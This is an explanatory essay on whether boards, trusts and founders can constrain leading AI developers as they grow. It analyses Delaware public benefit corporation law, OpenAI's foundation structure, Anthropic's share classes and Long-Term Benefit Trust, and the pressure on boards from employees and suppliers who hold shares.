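# Can boards still constrain AI companies as they grow richer and their systems more capable?

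## What it means for a board to constrain an AI company

A board of directors holds legal authority over a corporation and its managers. More depends on the boards of companies that develop advanced AI than on most boards. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, both say that their technology could do great harm to the public as well as great good. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its account of its own governance, compares the possible side effects of AI with factory pollution and the risks that banks pose to the financial system, and argues that such effects call for stronger checks inside the company than corporate law supplies by default. A board can act before a regulator or a court has anything to act on. It is less clear whether a board can act against the wishes of the people who run the company.

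### What a board does and who chooses it

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, as are OpenAI's commercial company and most large American companies, so Delaware law sets the basic terms for their boards. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board either manages the company's business or directs those who do. In a large company, it directs them. The board chooses and can dismiss the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. It also settles long-term strategy, oversees risk and approves large transactions, some of which then go to a stockholder vote. According to the State of Delaware's plain-language guide, *The Delaware Way*, directors must make good-faith efforts to see that the company has policies for obeying the law and that senior managers follow them.

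Stockholders elect the directors, normally at an annual meeting. Under the default rules in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, each share carries one vote and the candidate with the most votes wins the seat, so an unopposed candidate can win with a single vote. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director at any time, with or without cause. A company can change these defaults in its charter, the founding document it files with the state. The charter may give one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, and then only holders of that class can remove those directors without cause.

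This allows for what some legal scholars call a mission guardian, a person or body that holds control rights to protect the company's stated purpose but doesn't have a normal investor's stake. A trust has this role at Anthropic, and a nonprofit foundation has it at OpenAI. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) consider such arrangements more promising than statements of purpose because the arrangements settle who makes decisions and who picks the decision-makers.

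Directors owe the company and its stockholders fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and courts step in only for gross negligence. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company, not for themselves. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors have no personal interest in it and make it with care and in good faith. Directors who study a product and then refuse to launch it therefore run little risk of losing a lawsuit.

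Directors of an ordinary company may consider the interests of employees, customers or the public only so far as doing so benefits the stockholders financially. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company, to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and one or more public benefits named in its charter. At least every two years, the company must report to its stockholders on how well it has promoted those benefits and interests. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both PBCs.

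Delaware authorised public benefit corporations (PBCs) in 2013, but no court there explained what the duty to balance interests requires of their directors until July 29, 2026. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their studies. MPower was running out of cash, and a committee of independent directors accepted a rescue from two of its lenders. The lenders could convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the company's last funding round, which would raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better offer. When an ordinary company sells control, its directors must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders, a rule known as Revlon after a 1986 case. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control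 Transaction* (2026) reports that the judge held that this rule does not govern PBC directors and dismissed the suit.

The dismissal rested on a safe harbour in the statute. A PBC director's balancing decision satisfies the duty to stockholders if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". According to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, the judge took the last phrase to rule out only corporate waste. That standard is easy to meet, and although the ruling concerned a change of control, the safe harbour covers any balancing decision. A PBC board that gives up revenue on public grounds is therefore well protected legally.

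Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can meet their legal duty by considering the public interest and then taking the profitable course. Only stockholders above a minimum holding may sue over how directors balance the two. McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that a benefit corporation can use the public interest as a pretext while profit remains its real motive. Anthropic partly agrees, saying that PBC status permits directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public. The status also widens the grounds on which directors may say no, but gives them no new power to make a chief executive or anyone else comply.

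### Formal authority and effective power

A board's veto over a product launch can be legally secure and still fail to keep the product off the market. Suppose the directors judge a new product unsafe and prepare to vote it down. The forty engineers who built it own shares that will be worth far more after a launch, and a rival has offered to hire all of them. If the board votes no, the engineers will leave and the rival will release much the same product within months. The company will have nobody able to build its next product, which might ruin it.

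A board's formal authority is its legal right to decide. Its effective power is what it can do and sustain, given how staff, investors, customers and rivals will respond. For example, a board may have formal authority over a decision but little effective power if its engineers would respond by leaving for a rival that has offered them jobs. If the rival withdraws its offer, the engineers may complain but stay, and the board gains effective power without any change to its charter.

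Economists have studied a neighbouring distinction. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate the right to decide from "real authority", their term for effective control over decisions, and trace the gap between the two to information. Their model has a principal and an agent, and a board and its management are the first example they give. Management looks for a project and learns what the options are worth with probability *e*. The board makes its own inquiry and learns the same with probability *E*. An informed board picks the project it likes best, worth *B*. An uninformed board approves whatever an informed management proposes, since picking blindly could be worse, and can expect only a fraction α of *B*. The board's expected payoff is therefore

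*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of the directors' time and effort. Management gets its own way with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. Suppose that management is informed nine times in ten. If the board is informed half the time, management decides in 45% of cases. If the directors become so busy that they are informed only a fifth of the time, the figure rises to 72%, though nobody has changed a word of the charter.

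The board inquires until the gain from a little more inquiry, (1 − α*e*) × *B*, equals the extra cost. Directors therefore inquire less when they trust management more or think it better informed. Some of this loss of control is worthwhile, because managers put less effort into finding good projects when they expect the board to overrule them.

In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, an informed board gets its way. The imaginary board above knew exactly what it wanted but still couldn't get it, because the engineers could quit. Aghion and Tirole mention quitting only in a variant of the model, for cases in which the principal's choice would badly hurt the agent. An AI company's board can fail to constrain it either because the board doesn't know enough to object or because objecting would do more damage than the board can accept.

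Capacity to constrain is a governing body's power in practice to make managers do something they otherwise wouldn't, or to stop them from doing something they otherwise would. The governing body may be a board, a trust or a controlling shareholder. Its power varies with the decision, so a board may be able to delay a launch by a month but not cancel it. Voting records are poor evidence of this power because a board that never says no may be powerless, may agree with its managers, or may be so powerful that managers drop risky plans before a vote. Better evidence comes from cases where the governing body and management wanted different things and outsiders can see who gave way.

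### A board's tools, from weakest to strongest

The mildest thing a board can do is ask for information. The law lets directors rely in good faith on what officers and employees tell them, though directors are expected to read it critically. But the people who know the answer may have reason not to give it fully. In Aghion and Tirole's analysis, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from the superior's does better by withholding information, because an informed superior will overrule him. A strong veto can therefore reduce the information a board needs to use it well. Written rights to information help up to a point. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), an account by lawyers who advised Anthropic on the design, explains that the trustees may request whatever is reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but that the company may withhold some things, such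 as confidential customer information.

A board can also set policy, such as a rule that no system goes on sale before it passes certain tests. The board can adopt this rule by itself and give a committee of directors the power to apply it. It then needs managers who follow the rule under deadline pressure, testers who report bad results, and someone willing to tell the directors about a breach.

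A majority of the directors present at a valid meeting is enough to refuse approval. But the decision has to reach the board in time. Aghion and Tirole observe that directors who wait for the finished documents usually end up having to rubber-stamp the annual report. If management may act first and the board may only reverse the decision later, the reversal itself does harm, so the board will step in only when it expects to prevent a greater harm. Withdrawing a system that customers have built their businesses on is more damaging than never releasing it. A refusal also holds only if the staff, investors and customers it disappoints stay with the company.

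Directors can usually also dismiss the chief executive on their own authority. For the dismissal to last, they need a successor who will take the job, senior staff who will work for the successor, and investors and suppliers who will keep dealing with the company. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned as chief executive about a week later. Managers answer awkward questions and obey unwelcome policies partly because the directors could replace them, so a board that clearly cannot dismiss its chief executive has less influence over smaller matters too.

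The most drastic way to constrain a company is to sell or close it, and directors cannot legally do either alone. The Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* subchapter requires a majority of the outstanding voting shares to approve a sale of substantially all the assets. Dissolution requires the same shareholder vote, after a majority of the whole board has resolved on it. A sale also needs a buyer, preferably one who will be more careful with the technology than the present managers. If the company closes instead, its staff can take what they know to a competitor.

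### Three meanings of growth

People who disagree about whether growth weakens boards often mean different things by "growth". One meaning is an increase in size, such as more revenue, more employees or a higher valuation. Revenue could help a board, because a company that can fund itself from sales can withstand a delayed launch and reject an investor's conditions. But a larger company also makes more decisions than its directors can follow, which is the overload in Aghion and Tirole's model, and its staff and partners stand to lose more money when the board says no.

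Market power is a company's ability to keep its prices, terms or customers without rivals undercutting it. Size alone does not prove it, because even a company with enormous sales may lose them when a rival cuts prices. A board should find it easier to be cautious when customers and engineers have nowhere better to go. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe the opposite case, where profit-seeking rivals raise more capital, hire away engineers and keep going while the careful company waits. But market power could also protect poor managers, because their mistakes would take longer to drive customers away, and directors would lose that warning sign.

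Capability means what a company's systems can do, including work its staff used to do. If AI takes over much of the engineering, the board should have less to fear from engineers threatening to walk out. But the chief executive would also need fewer people's cooperation to carry out a plan the board dislikes. More capable systems may also be harder for directors to judge, and faster development leaves them less time to do it. Aghion and Tirole list urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates.

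These changes need not happen together. A company can double its revenue while competition gets fiercer, or build a far more capable system that earns little, so evidence about the effect of one kind of growth does not establish the effect of another. The question is whether an AI company's governing body can impose more or fewer decisions on an unwilling management, and keep them in force, as the company gains revenue, market power or more capable systems. The body's formal authority may stay the same throughout, or it may change if investors demand new control terms in return for funding. Such a change will be visible in the company's documents.

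The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* sets out the view that boards lose power as AI companies grow, because the companies depend on suppliers and employees who hold large stakes in future profits and will push for profit whatever the charter says. A second view is that control rights can last if founders build them in advance. Anthropic's trust is a test of this view. Morley and colleagues, like Anthropic itself, call the trust an experiment, though the supermajority of stockholders needed to change it without the trustees' consent rises over time. Fried and Reiter (2026) warn in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that such rights can be dangerously strong, because holders who answer to no investor may damage both the company and the purpose they were meant to protect.

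## Who holds control at the leading AI developers

Of the five leading American AI developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have a mission guardian. At the other three, founders hold the deciding votes: Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, Elon Musk at SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI in early 2026, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Outside investors cannot choose a new board at any of the five unless a founder or a guardian agrees. The table shows who holds control as of December 2026.

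| Company | Who elects the board | Who can outvote whom | Public purpose in the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation's choice of directors prevails over any investor's | Yes (PBC) |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust fills four seats of seven; the founders decide the other three | The trust's directors can outvote the rest of the board; the founders can outvote all other stockholders | Yes (PBC) |
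| Alphabet | Stockholders | Page and Brin together outvote everyone else | No |
| Meta | Stockholders | Zuckerberg outvotes everyone else | No |
| SpaceX | Stockholders | Musk outvotes everyone else | No; xAI gave up its benefit status before the merger |

### Founders' votes at Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet

A founder who sells shares to raise money normally gives up votes. Many technology companies avoid this by issuing classes of stock with unequal votes. Of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 41% had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

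Zuckerberg has more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). Shares with ten votes each can produce a gap that wide. If a founder owns 14 of every 100 shares with ten votes each, and the other 86 carry one vote each, he has 140 of the 226 votes, or 62%.

Meta's directors, like any other board, have the formal authority to dismiss their chief executive. But if they dismissed Zuckerberg, he could use his votes to replace them with directors who would reappoint him. A board in this position can advise the chief executive, slow him down or resign in protest, but it cannot keep him out of the job.

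SpaceX is in much the same position. Musk is its chief executive and holds shares with extra votes. According to filings with the Federal Communications Commission before the merger, he controlled more than three-quarters of the vote. His AI company, xAI, also once had a public purpose. CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had started as a Nevada benefit corporation, a status similar to that of a Delaware PBC, and had dropped that status by May 2024. People with enough votes to amend a company's charter can remove its public purpose when they no longer want to keep it.

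Alphabet differs because its controlling stockholders do not run the company. Its Class B shares carry ten votes each, its Class A shares one and its Class C shares none. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the Class B stock and have together held slightly more than half of the votes for years. Both are directors, but the chief executive is Sundar Pichai, who does not have enough votes to reverse his own dismissal. With the founders' support, the board could therefore remove him without being overruled. It could do little against the two founders acting together. If they disagreed, neither would have a majority, so the other stockholders would decide the vote.

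Google DeepMind has no outside stockholders, so Alphabet's board has formal authority over it. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are ordinary corporations, without a public benefit corporation's duty to weigh the public's interests. Anyone who wants these companies to be cautious has to persuade the founders who control them.

### OpenAI's foundation and its two boards

OpenAI's commercial company became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit above it, holds 26% of the equity and may appoint and remove all of the company's directors, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). This power comes from a separate Class N share, not from the 26% stake, which the other 74% would outvote in an ordinary election. If OpenAI issues new stock and the Foundation's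 stake falls to 20%, the Foundation will be entitled to less of the profit but will still elect every director.

OpenAI also signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general that gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee a power few boards put in writing. The committee may require changes to the company's safety measures, up to and including halting a model's release, even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

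On questions of safety and security, the memorandum also requires the company's directors to set aside the usual PBC balancing and consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' returns. On paper, this duty is stricter than any imposed by Delaware's PBC statute.

On OpenAI's organisation chart, the Foundation's board oversees the company's board, but most of the same people sit on both. When the restructuring took effect, Sam Altman was on both boards, and the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI added two bank chief executives to its directors in July 2026. In September, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board. He attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

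The Foundation's power to replace the company's directors is most useful when the two boards have different members, but so far their membership has mostly overlapped. Suppose the committee halts a release and the company's management goes ahead anyway. The Foundation's directors can remove the company's directors and appoint others who will dismiss the managers, but most of them would be voting to remove themselves. If they agreed with the halt, they could already enforce it from their seats on the company's board, and if they disagreed, they would be unlikely to use the Foundation's power.

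One advantage of the overlap is that directors who sit on both boards see the company's plans and accounts, whereas a separate foundation board might learn of a launch only when the public did. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that this access matters a good deal. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers the settlement better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly to hand out grants. But she also sees a drawback in the overlap, saying of directors on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

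The Foundation's 26% stake will pay for its charitable work, so halting a release could leave it with less to give away. It has no stockholders, and its directors choose their own successors. This protects them from investors who want faster growth, but it also means that no investor can remove them if they become inattentive.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic changed its voting structure as it prepared to go public. In August 2026, Weinberg and Pau reported that the company planned to give its founders extra votes to help insulate them from outside stockholders. The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* that the company then asked its existing stockholders to approve the change. Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, and its shares began trading on November 19. Zinner (2026) calculates in *Anthropic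 After the IPO* that the offering and a private sale to business partners together totaled nearly $120 billion.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock. Two carry a normal claim on profits, and the other three exist to assign votes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
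| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

A general vote is a vote on any matter that goes to stockholders as a whole, including the election of every director except those the trust chooses.

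Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner, citing the final prospectus. All of it is Class N, so the two own more than a quarter of the company but cannot vote on who runs it. The seven buyers in the private sale, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also received Class N stock. If a partner sells these shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally convert to Class A, which the buyer can vote. Several partners also have rights under supply and financing contracts, which may give them other influence.

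Anthropic's public investors hold Class A stock and can vote. But the prospectus, as quoted by Lichtenberg, warns that they generally won't affect the result of any stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote."

### The seven seats

Six of the seven seats on Anthropic's board were filled in October 2026, shortly before the listing, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with voting preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust could elect four directors but had chosen only three: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

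After the listing, the trust still elects four directors, and public investors have no vote on those seats. The other three now come from the general vote. The founders, voting together, have at least 50.1% of that vote, so they can fill all three seats even if every public investor opposes their candidates.

Before the listing, outside investors could fill one board seat against the founders' wishes, but now they can't fill any. Anthropic's growth has so far moved formal authority away from investors and towards the founders, while the trust has kept its majority. Board members can now resist commercial pressure with less fear of a stockholder revolt. If they want to resist the founders, however, they have no more votes than before and can no longer hope for an ally elected by investors.

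The trust's majority is narrow. Its four directors can outvote the other three only if all four attend and agree, and their fiduciary duties do not require them to agree with one another or with the trust. If one of the four sides with management, the trust can remove that director later, but it will already have lost the vote.

The trust loses as much from an empty seat as from a defection. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by October 7. That left three directors from the trust and three others. Under the charter then in force, loops explains, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. For more than four months, the trust lacked the board majority it was entitled to, and a united management side could have won on most questions. The trust could have ended this at any time by appointing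 a director. Zinner adds that one of the trust's four seats now needs another approval besides the trust's, so the trust may not always be able to fill every seat on its own.

When all four of the trust's directors are in place, they can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and neither the founders nor the public could remove them for it in a general vote. Amodei would probably remain a director, since the founders' share decides his seat. His successor would then report to a board that included him and two of his allies.

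The founders can also veto a sale or dissolution of Anthropic, because either requires a stockholder majority and their shares alone make up that majority. The trust's directors could therefore replace the company's managers but could not sell or close it over the founders' objections. The board has to approve any sale first, so the founders could not force one through without the directors.

### Why new shares do not dilute the founders

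Founders with ten-vote shares can still lose control if their company issues enough stock. A founder with 100 million of these shares has a billion votes, which is 52.6% of the total if public shareholders have 900 million. If the company then sells the public another 200 million one-vote shares to pay for data centres, the founder's portion drops to 47.6%, which is no longer a majority.

Anthropic's Class F share has no fixed number of votes. It carries whatever number equals 50.1% of the total. If the Class A shares have *A* votes between them, the founders' share has

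*F* = (0.501 ÷ 0.499) × *A* ≈ 1.004 × *A*.

With 10 billion Class A votes outstanding, the founders' share has about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic doubles the Class A votes to 20 billion, the founders' share rises to about 20.08 billion, which is 50.1% of the total in both cases. The founders would keep control of the general vote even if Anthropic sold stock every year to pay for computers.

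The trust's position doesn't depend on the number of shares either. Anthropic states that the directors elected by the trust will make up a majority of the authorised board, so the company cannot outnumber them by adding seats for other people's candidates.

The founders could also give away most of their wealth without losing control. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. He also reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for charitable and other mission-related uses. By those figures, the founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. If they keep their pledges, they will own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the general vote.

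The Founder LLC holds the Class F share. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists its members as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) notes that the filing leaves out Mann, whom the company still calls a co-founder. Any four of the seven members can direct the share's entire 50.1% vote. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A vote, so a 60–40 split among Class A holders becomes a 60–40 split overall. While the Class F share exists, public investors could decide an election only in this case.

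The share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The general vote would then belong to Class A holders, who could elect the three directors the founders now choose. This would take time because, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board would then divide into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, and only one group would be up for election each year. Companies used to adopt this arrangement to fend off hostile takeovers, but large American companies have mostly abandoned it. The trust would keep its right to elect a majority of the board, since the Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as their share lasts, and that the trust will run it once enough of them have left.

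### The trustees

The trust has seats for five trustees, four of which were filled at the time of the listing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. The trustees do not answer to stockholders, and they elect new trustees by majority vote to renewable one-year terms, with no term limit.

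Anthropic's trustees have to tell the board's nominating and governance committee before they appoint a new trustee, as Zinner notes. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq's rules normally call for independent directors on such a committee, but KSL reports that Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board. That exemption allows Amodei to serve. The advance notice gives management time to object to a new trustee, but it doesn't give Amodei a veto.

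Anthropic's trust has little direct authority over what the company does. According to Popular AI, the prospectus gives the trust no role in daily management or strategy, and limits it to choosing directors and giving advice. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a stronger body that can block important company decisions. The two accounts may be compatible. Anthropic must notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and loops infers that this notice allows the trust to act through its directors. The trust could then stop the transfer, but only if enough directors voted as it wished.

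The board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October, Narasimhan and Liddell, were both directors elected by the trust. It is less clear who would make the final decision on a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor interviewed by Stokel-Walker, had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required management to defer to the board on a release. OpenAI's memorandum is more specific because it names the committee that can halt a release.

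### Who can override the trust

Anthropic built the trust with an investor override, which let stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agreed. Morley and colleagues present the override as a safeguard for stockholders against what the trustees might do. They write that the required majority was meant to rise because the company would learn from experience and would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

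The size of that majority has always been hard to determine. An earlier version of Anthropic's charter, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, sets a threshold of 85% of the voting power, excluding the trust's own shares and non-voting preferred stock. It also allows separate majorities of several classes instead, including 75% of most of the voting preferred stock. But AI Lab Watch doubted that this was the override Anthropic had described in public, and suggested that the actual override might be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

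loops came to a similar view of the charter in force in October 2026. It gave other stockholders no way to override the trust. It did allow the trust's stock to become ordinary common stock, but only with the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes. Any means of removing the trust against its will would therefore have to be in the trust agreement. The 85% figure may never have been the override threshold at all.

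Even if it was, the listing would have changed its effect. The rule was written to let investors remove the trust, but Class A holders together have 49.9% of the general vote, so they could not reach the required 85% without the founders. If the founders voted their 50.1% in favor, an override would still need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. The alternative route could hardly have survived as written, because it counted the votes of preferred stock, and all five of the listed company's stock classes are common stock.

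Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as setting up a different override, in which the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The new Class E stock fits this reading. It belongs to employees other than the founders, has no economic value and votes only on certain matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. Mowshowitz's summary doesn't give the majority each group needs. Stokel-Walker reports more generally that changing the structure takes substantial agreement from several parties.

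It is unclear whether outside investors still have an override of their own. As late as June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. If Mowshowitz is right, the managers whom the trust's directors supervise, and their staff, can now overrule the trust. Investors would probably use an override if the trust cost them too much money, while founders and employees could use one if the trust's directors dismissed a chief executive they wanted to keep. Employees could also refuse to join the founders, and the trust would then remain in place. At OpenAI in November 2023, however, most of the staff sided with the chief executive within days.

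## The case that boards lose power as AI companies grow

Legal scholars who study why companies abandon a social purpose have mostly blamed shareholders. Since OpenAI's staff helped bring Sam Altman back in November 2023, some have focused on employees and suppliers who own shares.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for public companies' tendency to shed their social commitments over time. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), they assume that many shareholders care about pollution and other harms only to the extent that they feel responsible for them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* starts from their account of how takeover bidders exploit this.

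Suppose a company has a million shareholders with one share each. A bidder offers each of them $10 more than the share is worth and plans to recover the money by polluting a river, which will do $30 million of damage. A single owner who gave other people's losses half the weight of his own would refuse, because he would gain $10 million and count $15 million against it. But suppose a small shareholder who weighs losses the same way has a one in ten million chance of deciding whether the bid succeeds. He gains $10 by selling and counts only $1.50 against it, so he sells.

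The bidder wins even if every shareholder would rather have kept the river clean. Directors who want to keep their seats can foresee this, so they have the company pollute the river before a bidder can. Hart and Zingales add that directors tend to believe they have a legal duty to maximise the value of the shares, so a company can put profit ahead of its shareholders' other wishes even without a bidder.

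The remedies Hart and Zingales discuss take power from scattered shareholders. A founder can write the social purpose into the charter, keep shares with extra votes, or give control to a board like that of a charitable foundation. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried all three. A bidder needs the OpenAI Foundation's agreement to take over OpenAI, and the founders' agreement to take over Anthropic. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) also have little reason to think that profit is their only duty. If shareholders were the main danger, these two boards should be unusually free to put safety first.

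In December 2023, Roberto Tallarita, who teaches corporate law at Harvard, already expected even a creative governance structure to struggle against the profit motive, according to Board Agenda's summary of his *Harvard Business Review* article on the lessons of OpenAI. He wrote that nobody had yet designed a watertight protection against amoral drift. He also thought that a company serious about its social purpose had to constrain its executives as well as its investors. By that standard, Anthropic's listing met half the requirement, since it gave outside investors no control over any board seat but gave the founders a majority of the general vote.

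Tallarita did not think independent directors would be enough either. Directors who own no shares don't gain from a profitable launch, but they also have no incentive to spend months fighting one. Tallarita suggested incentives tied to the social goal and outside scrutiny of the board's decisions. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they have no such incentives either. Kevin Frazier, the law professor Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

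### Employees and suppliers who own shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) argues that the threat to boards comes less from shareholders than from what it calls superstakeholders. These are suppliers, partners or groups of employees that a company cannot do without and that it pays largely in its future profits. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards against ordinary shareholders, who were hardly a threat, while giving shares to superstakeholders, who had far more leverage. A company can carry on when an ordinary shareholder sells over a decision they dislike, but it may be unable to work if a hundred engineers leave or a cloud provider cuts off its service.

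AI companies pay in shares because scarce engineers and computing power are expensive, young companies have too little revenue to pay for them in cash, and banks are reluctant to lend to businesses that may fail. But payment in shares changes what the recipients want. An employee on a fixed salary generally prefers a cautious employer, because she could lose her job in a disaster but would earn nothing extra from a great success.

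Suppose instead that she owns shares worth $2 million, and that a hurried launch has a 60% chance of tripling their value and a 40% chance of wiping them out. On average, the launch would leave her with $3.6 million, a figure that doesn't include any harm to the public. If the launch fails, she can find another job within weeks, since rivals want people like her.

OpenAI's employees had a lot to lose in this way. When the board dismissed Altman, most of their wealth existed only on paper because they had had few chances to sell their shares. Outside investors began to talk of marking the shares down to zero. In a deal that closed later, in February 2024, employees sold shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

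Microsoft was OpenAI's investor and supplier, and during the crisis over Sam Altman's dismissal it also offered jobs to the whole staff. Much of its investment was believed to consist of credits for its own cloud service. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. Microsoft's share price fell when news of the dismissal broke, so the company had a reason to want the matter settled quickly.

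*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also speculates that OpenAI's directors acted as they did because they misjudged how employees and Microsoft would respond. They may have done so because their nonprofit had no shareholders and was somewhat removed from the commercial company's daily work. If so, the structure meant to shield the directors from pressure also kept them from recognizing how much of it they faced.

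### Law and bargaining

The argument has six steps. Four are about bargaining, meaning what each side can offer or withhold, and two are about law.

| Step | Depends on |
|---|---|
| The company needs capital, computing power and rare staff | Bargaining |
| It pays for them partly with a share of future profits | Bargaining |
| Staff may resign, and suppliers may withhold whatever their contracts do not oblige them to provide | Law |
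| The board cannot replace them before the company suffers serious damage | Bargaining |
| Hardly anyone can sue a board for giving in | Law |
| A refusal costs these groups more as the company grows | Bargaining |

If all six hold, a board that acts against profit will have to reverse itself, and directors who foresee this will not act. Stronger voting rights would not help them, because opponents can defeat the board without outvoting it.

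Time matters here as much as money. A team can resign in a day, but hiring and training replacements takes months, and a company that runs its systems on one provider's computers cannot move them in a week. A board could survive such a walkout if it had six months' notice, a second provider and a successor ready to take over.

The law protects stockholders better than it protects the public. PBC directors may favour either profit or the public, and the members of the public whose interests they are supposed to weigh cannot sue. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company and large, long-standing stockholders may sue to enforce the terms of its trust. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes that stockholders might sue trustees who harmed the company, but would be unlikely to sue trustees who allowed something dangerous and profitable. OpenAI is a partial exception, since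 a state attorney general can enforce the duties of a nonprofit's directors.

### Whether growth raises the pressure

The chapter's explanation of why AI companies pay in shares suggests that growth might help their boards. A company with large revenues can pay more in cash, and banks will lend to it. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) cites figures that show how quickly this can change. OpenAI had a net loss of $1.34 for every dollar of revenue in 2024. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, or about four cents per dollar. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of the year at $3.9 billion and considers the company profitable.

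But growth also raises the value of the shares that employees already have. An employee with a ten-thousandth of OpenAI owned $2.9 million of stock when the company was worth $29 billion, and $8 million when it was worth $80 billion. If cancelling a launch would reduce the company's value by a tenth, the employee would lose $290,000 in the first case and $800,000 in the second. Paying new recruits in cash would not change how much existing employees stand to lose.

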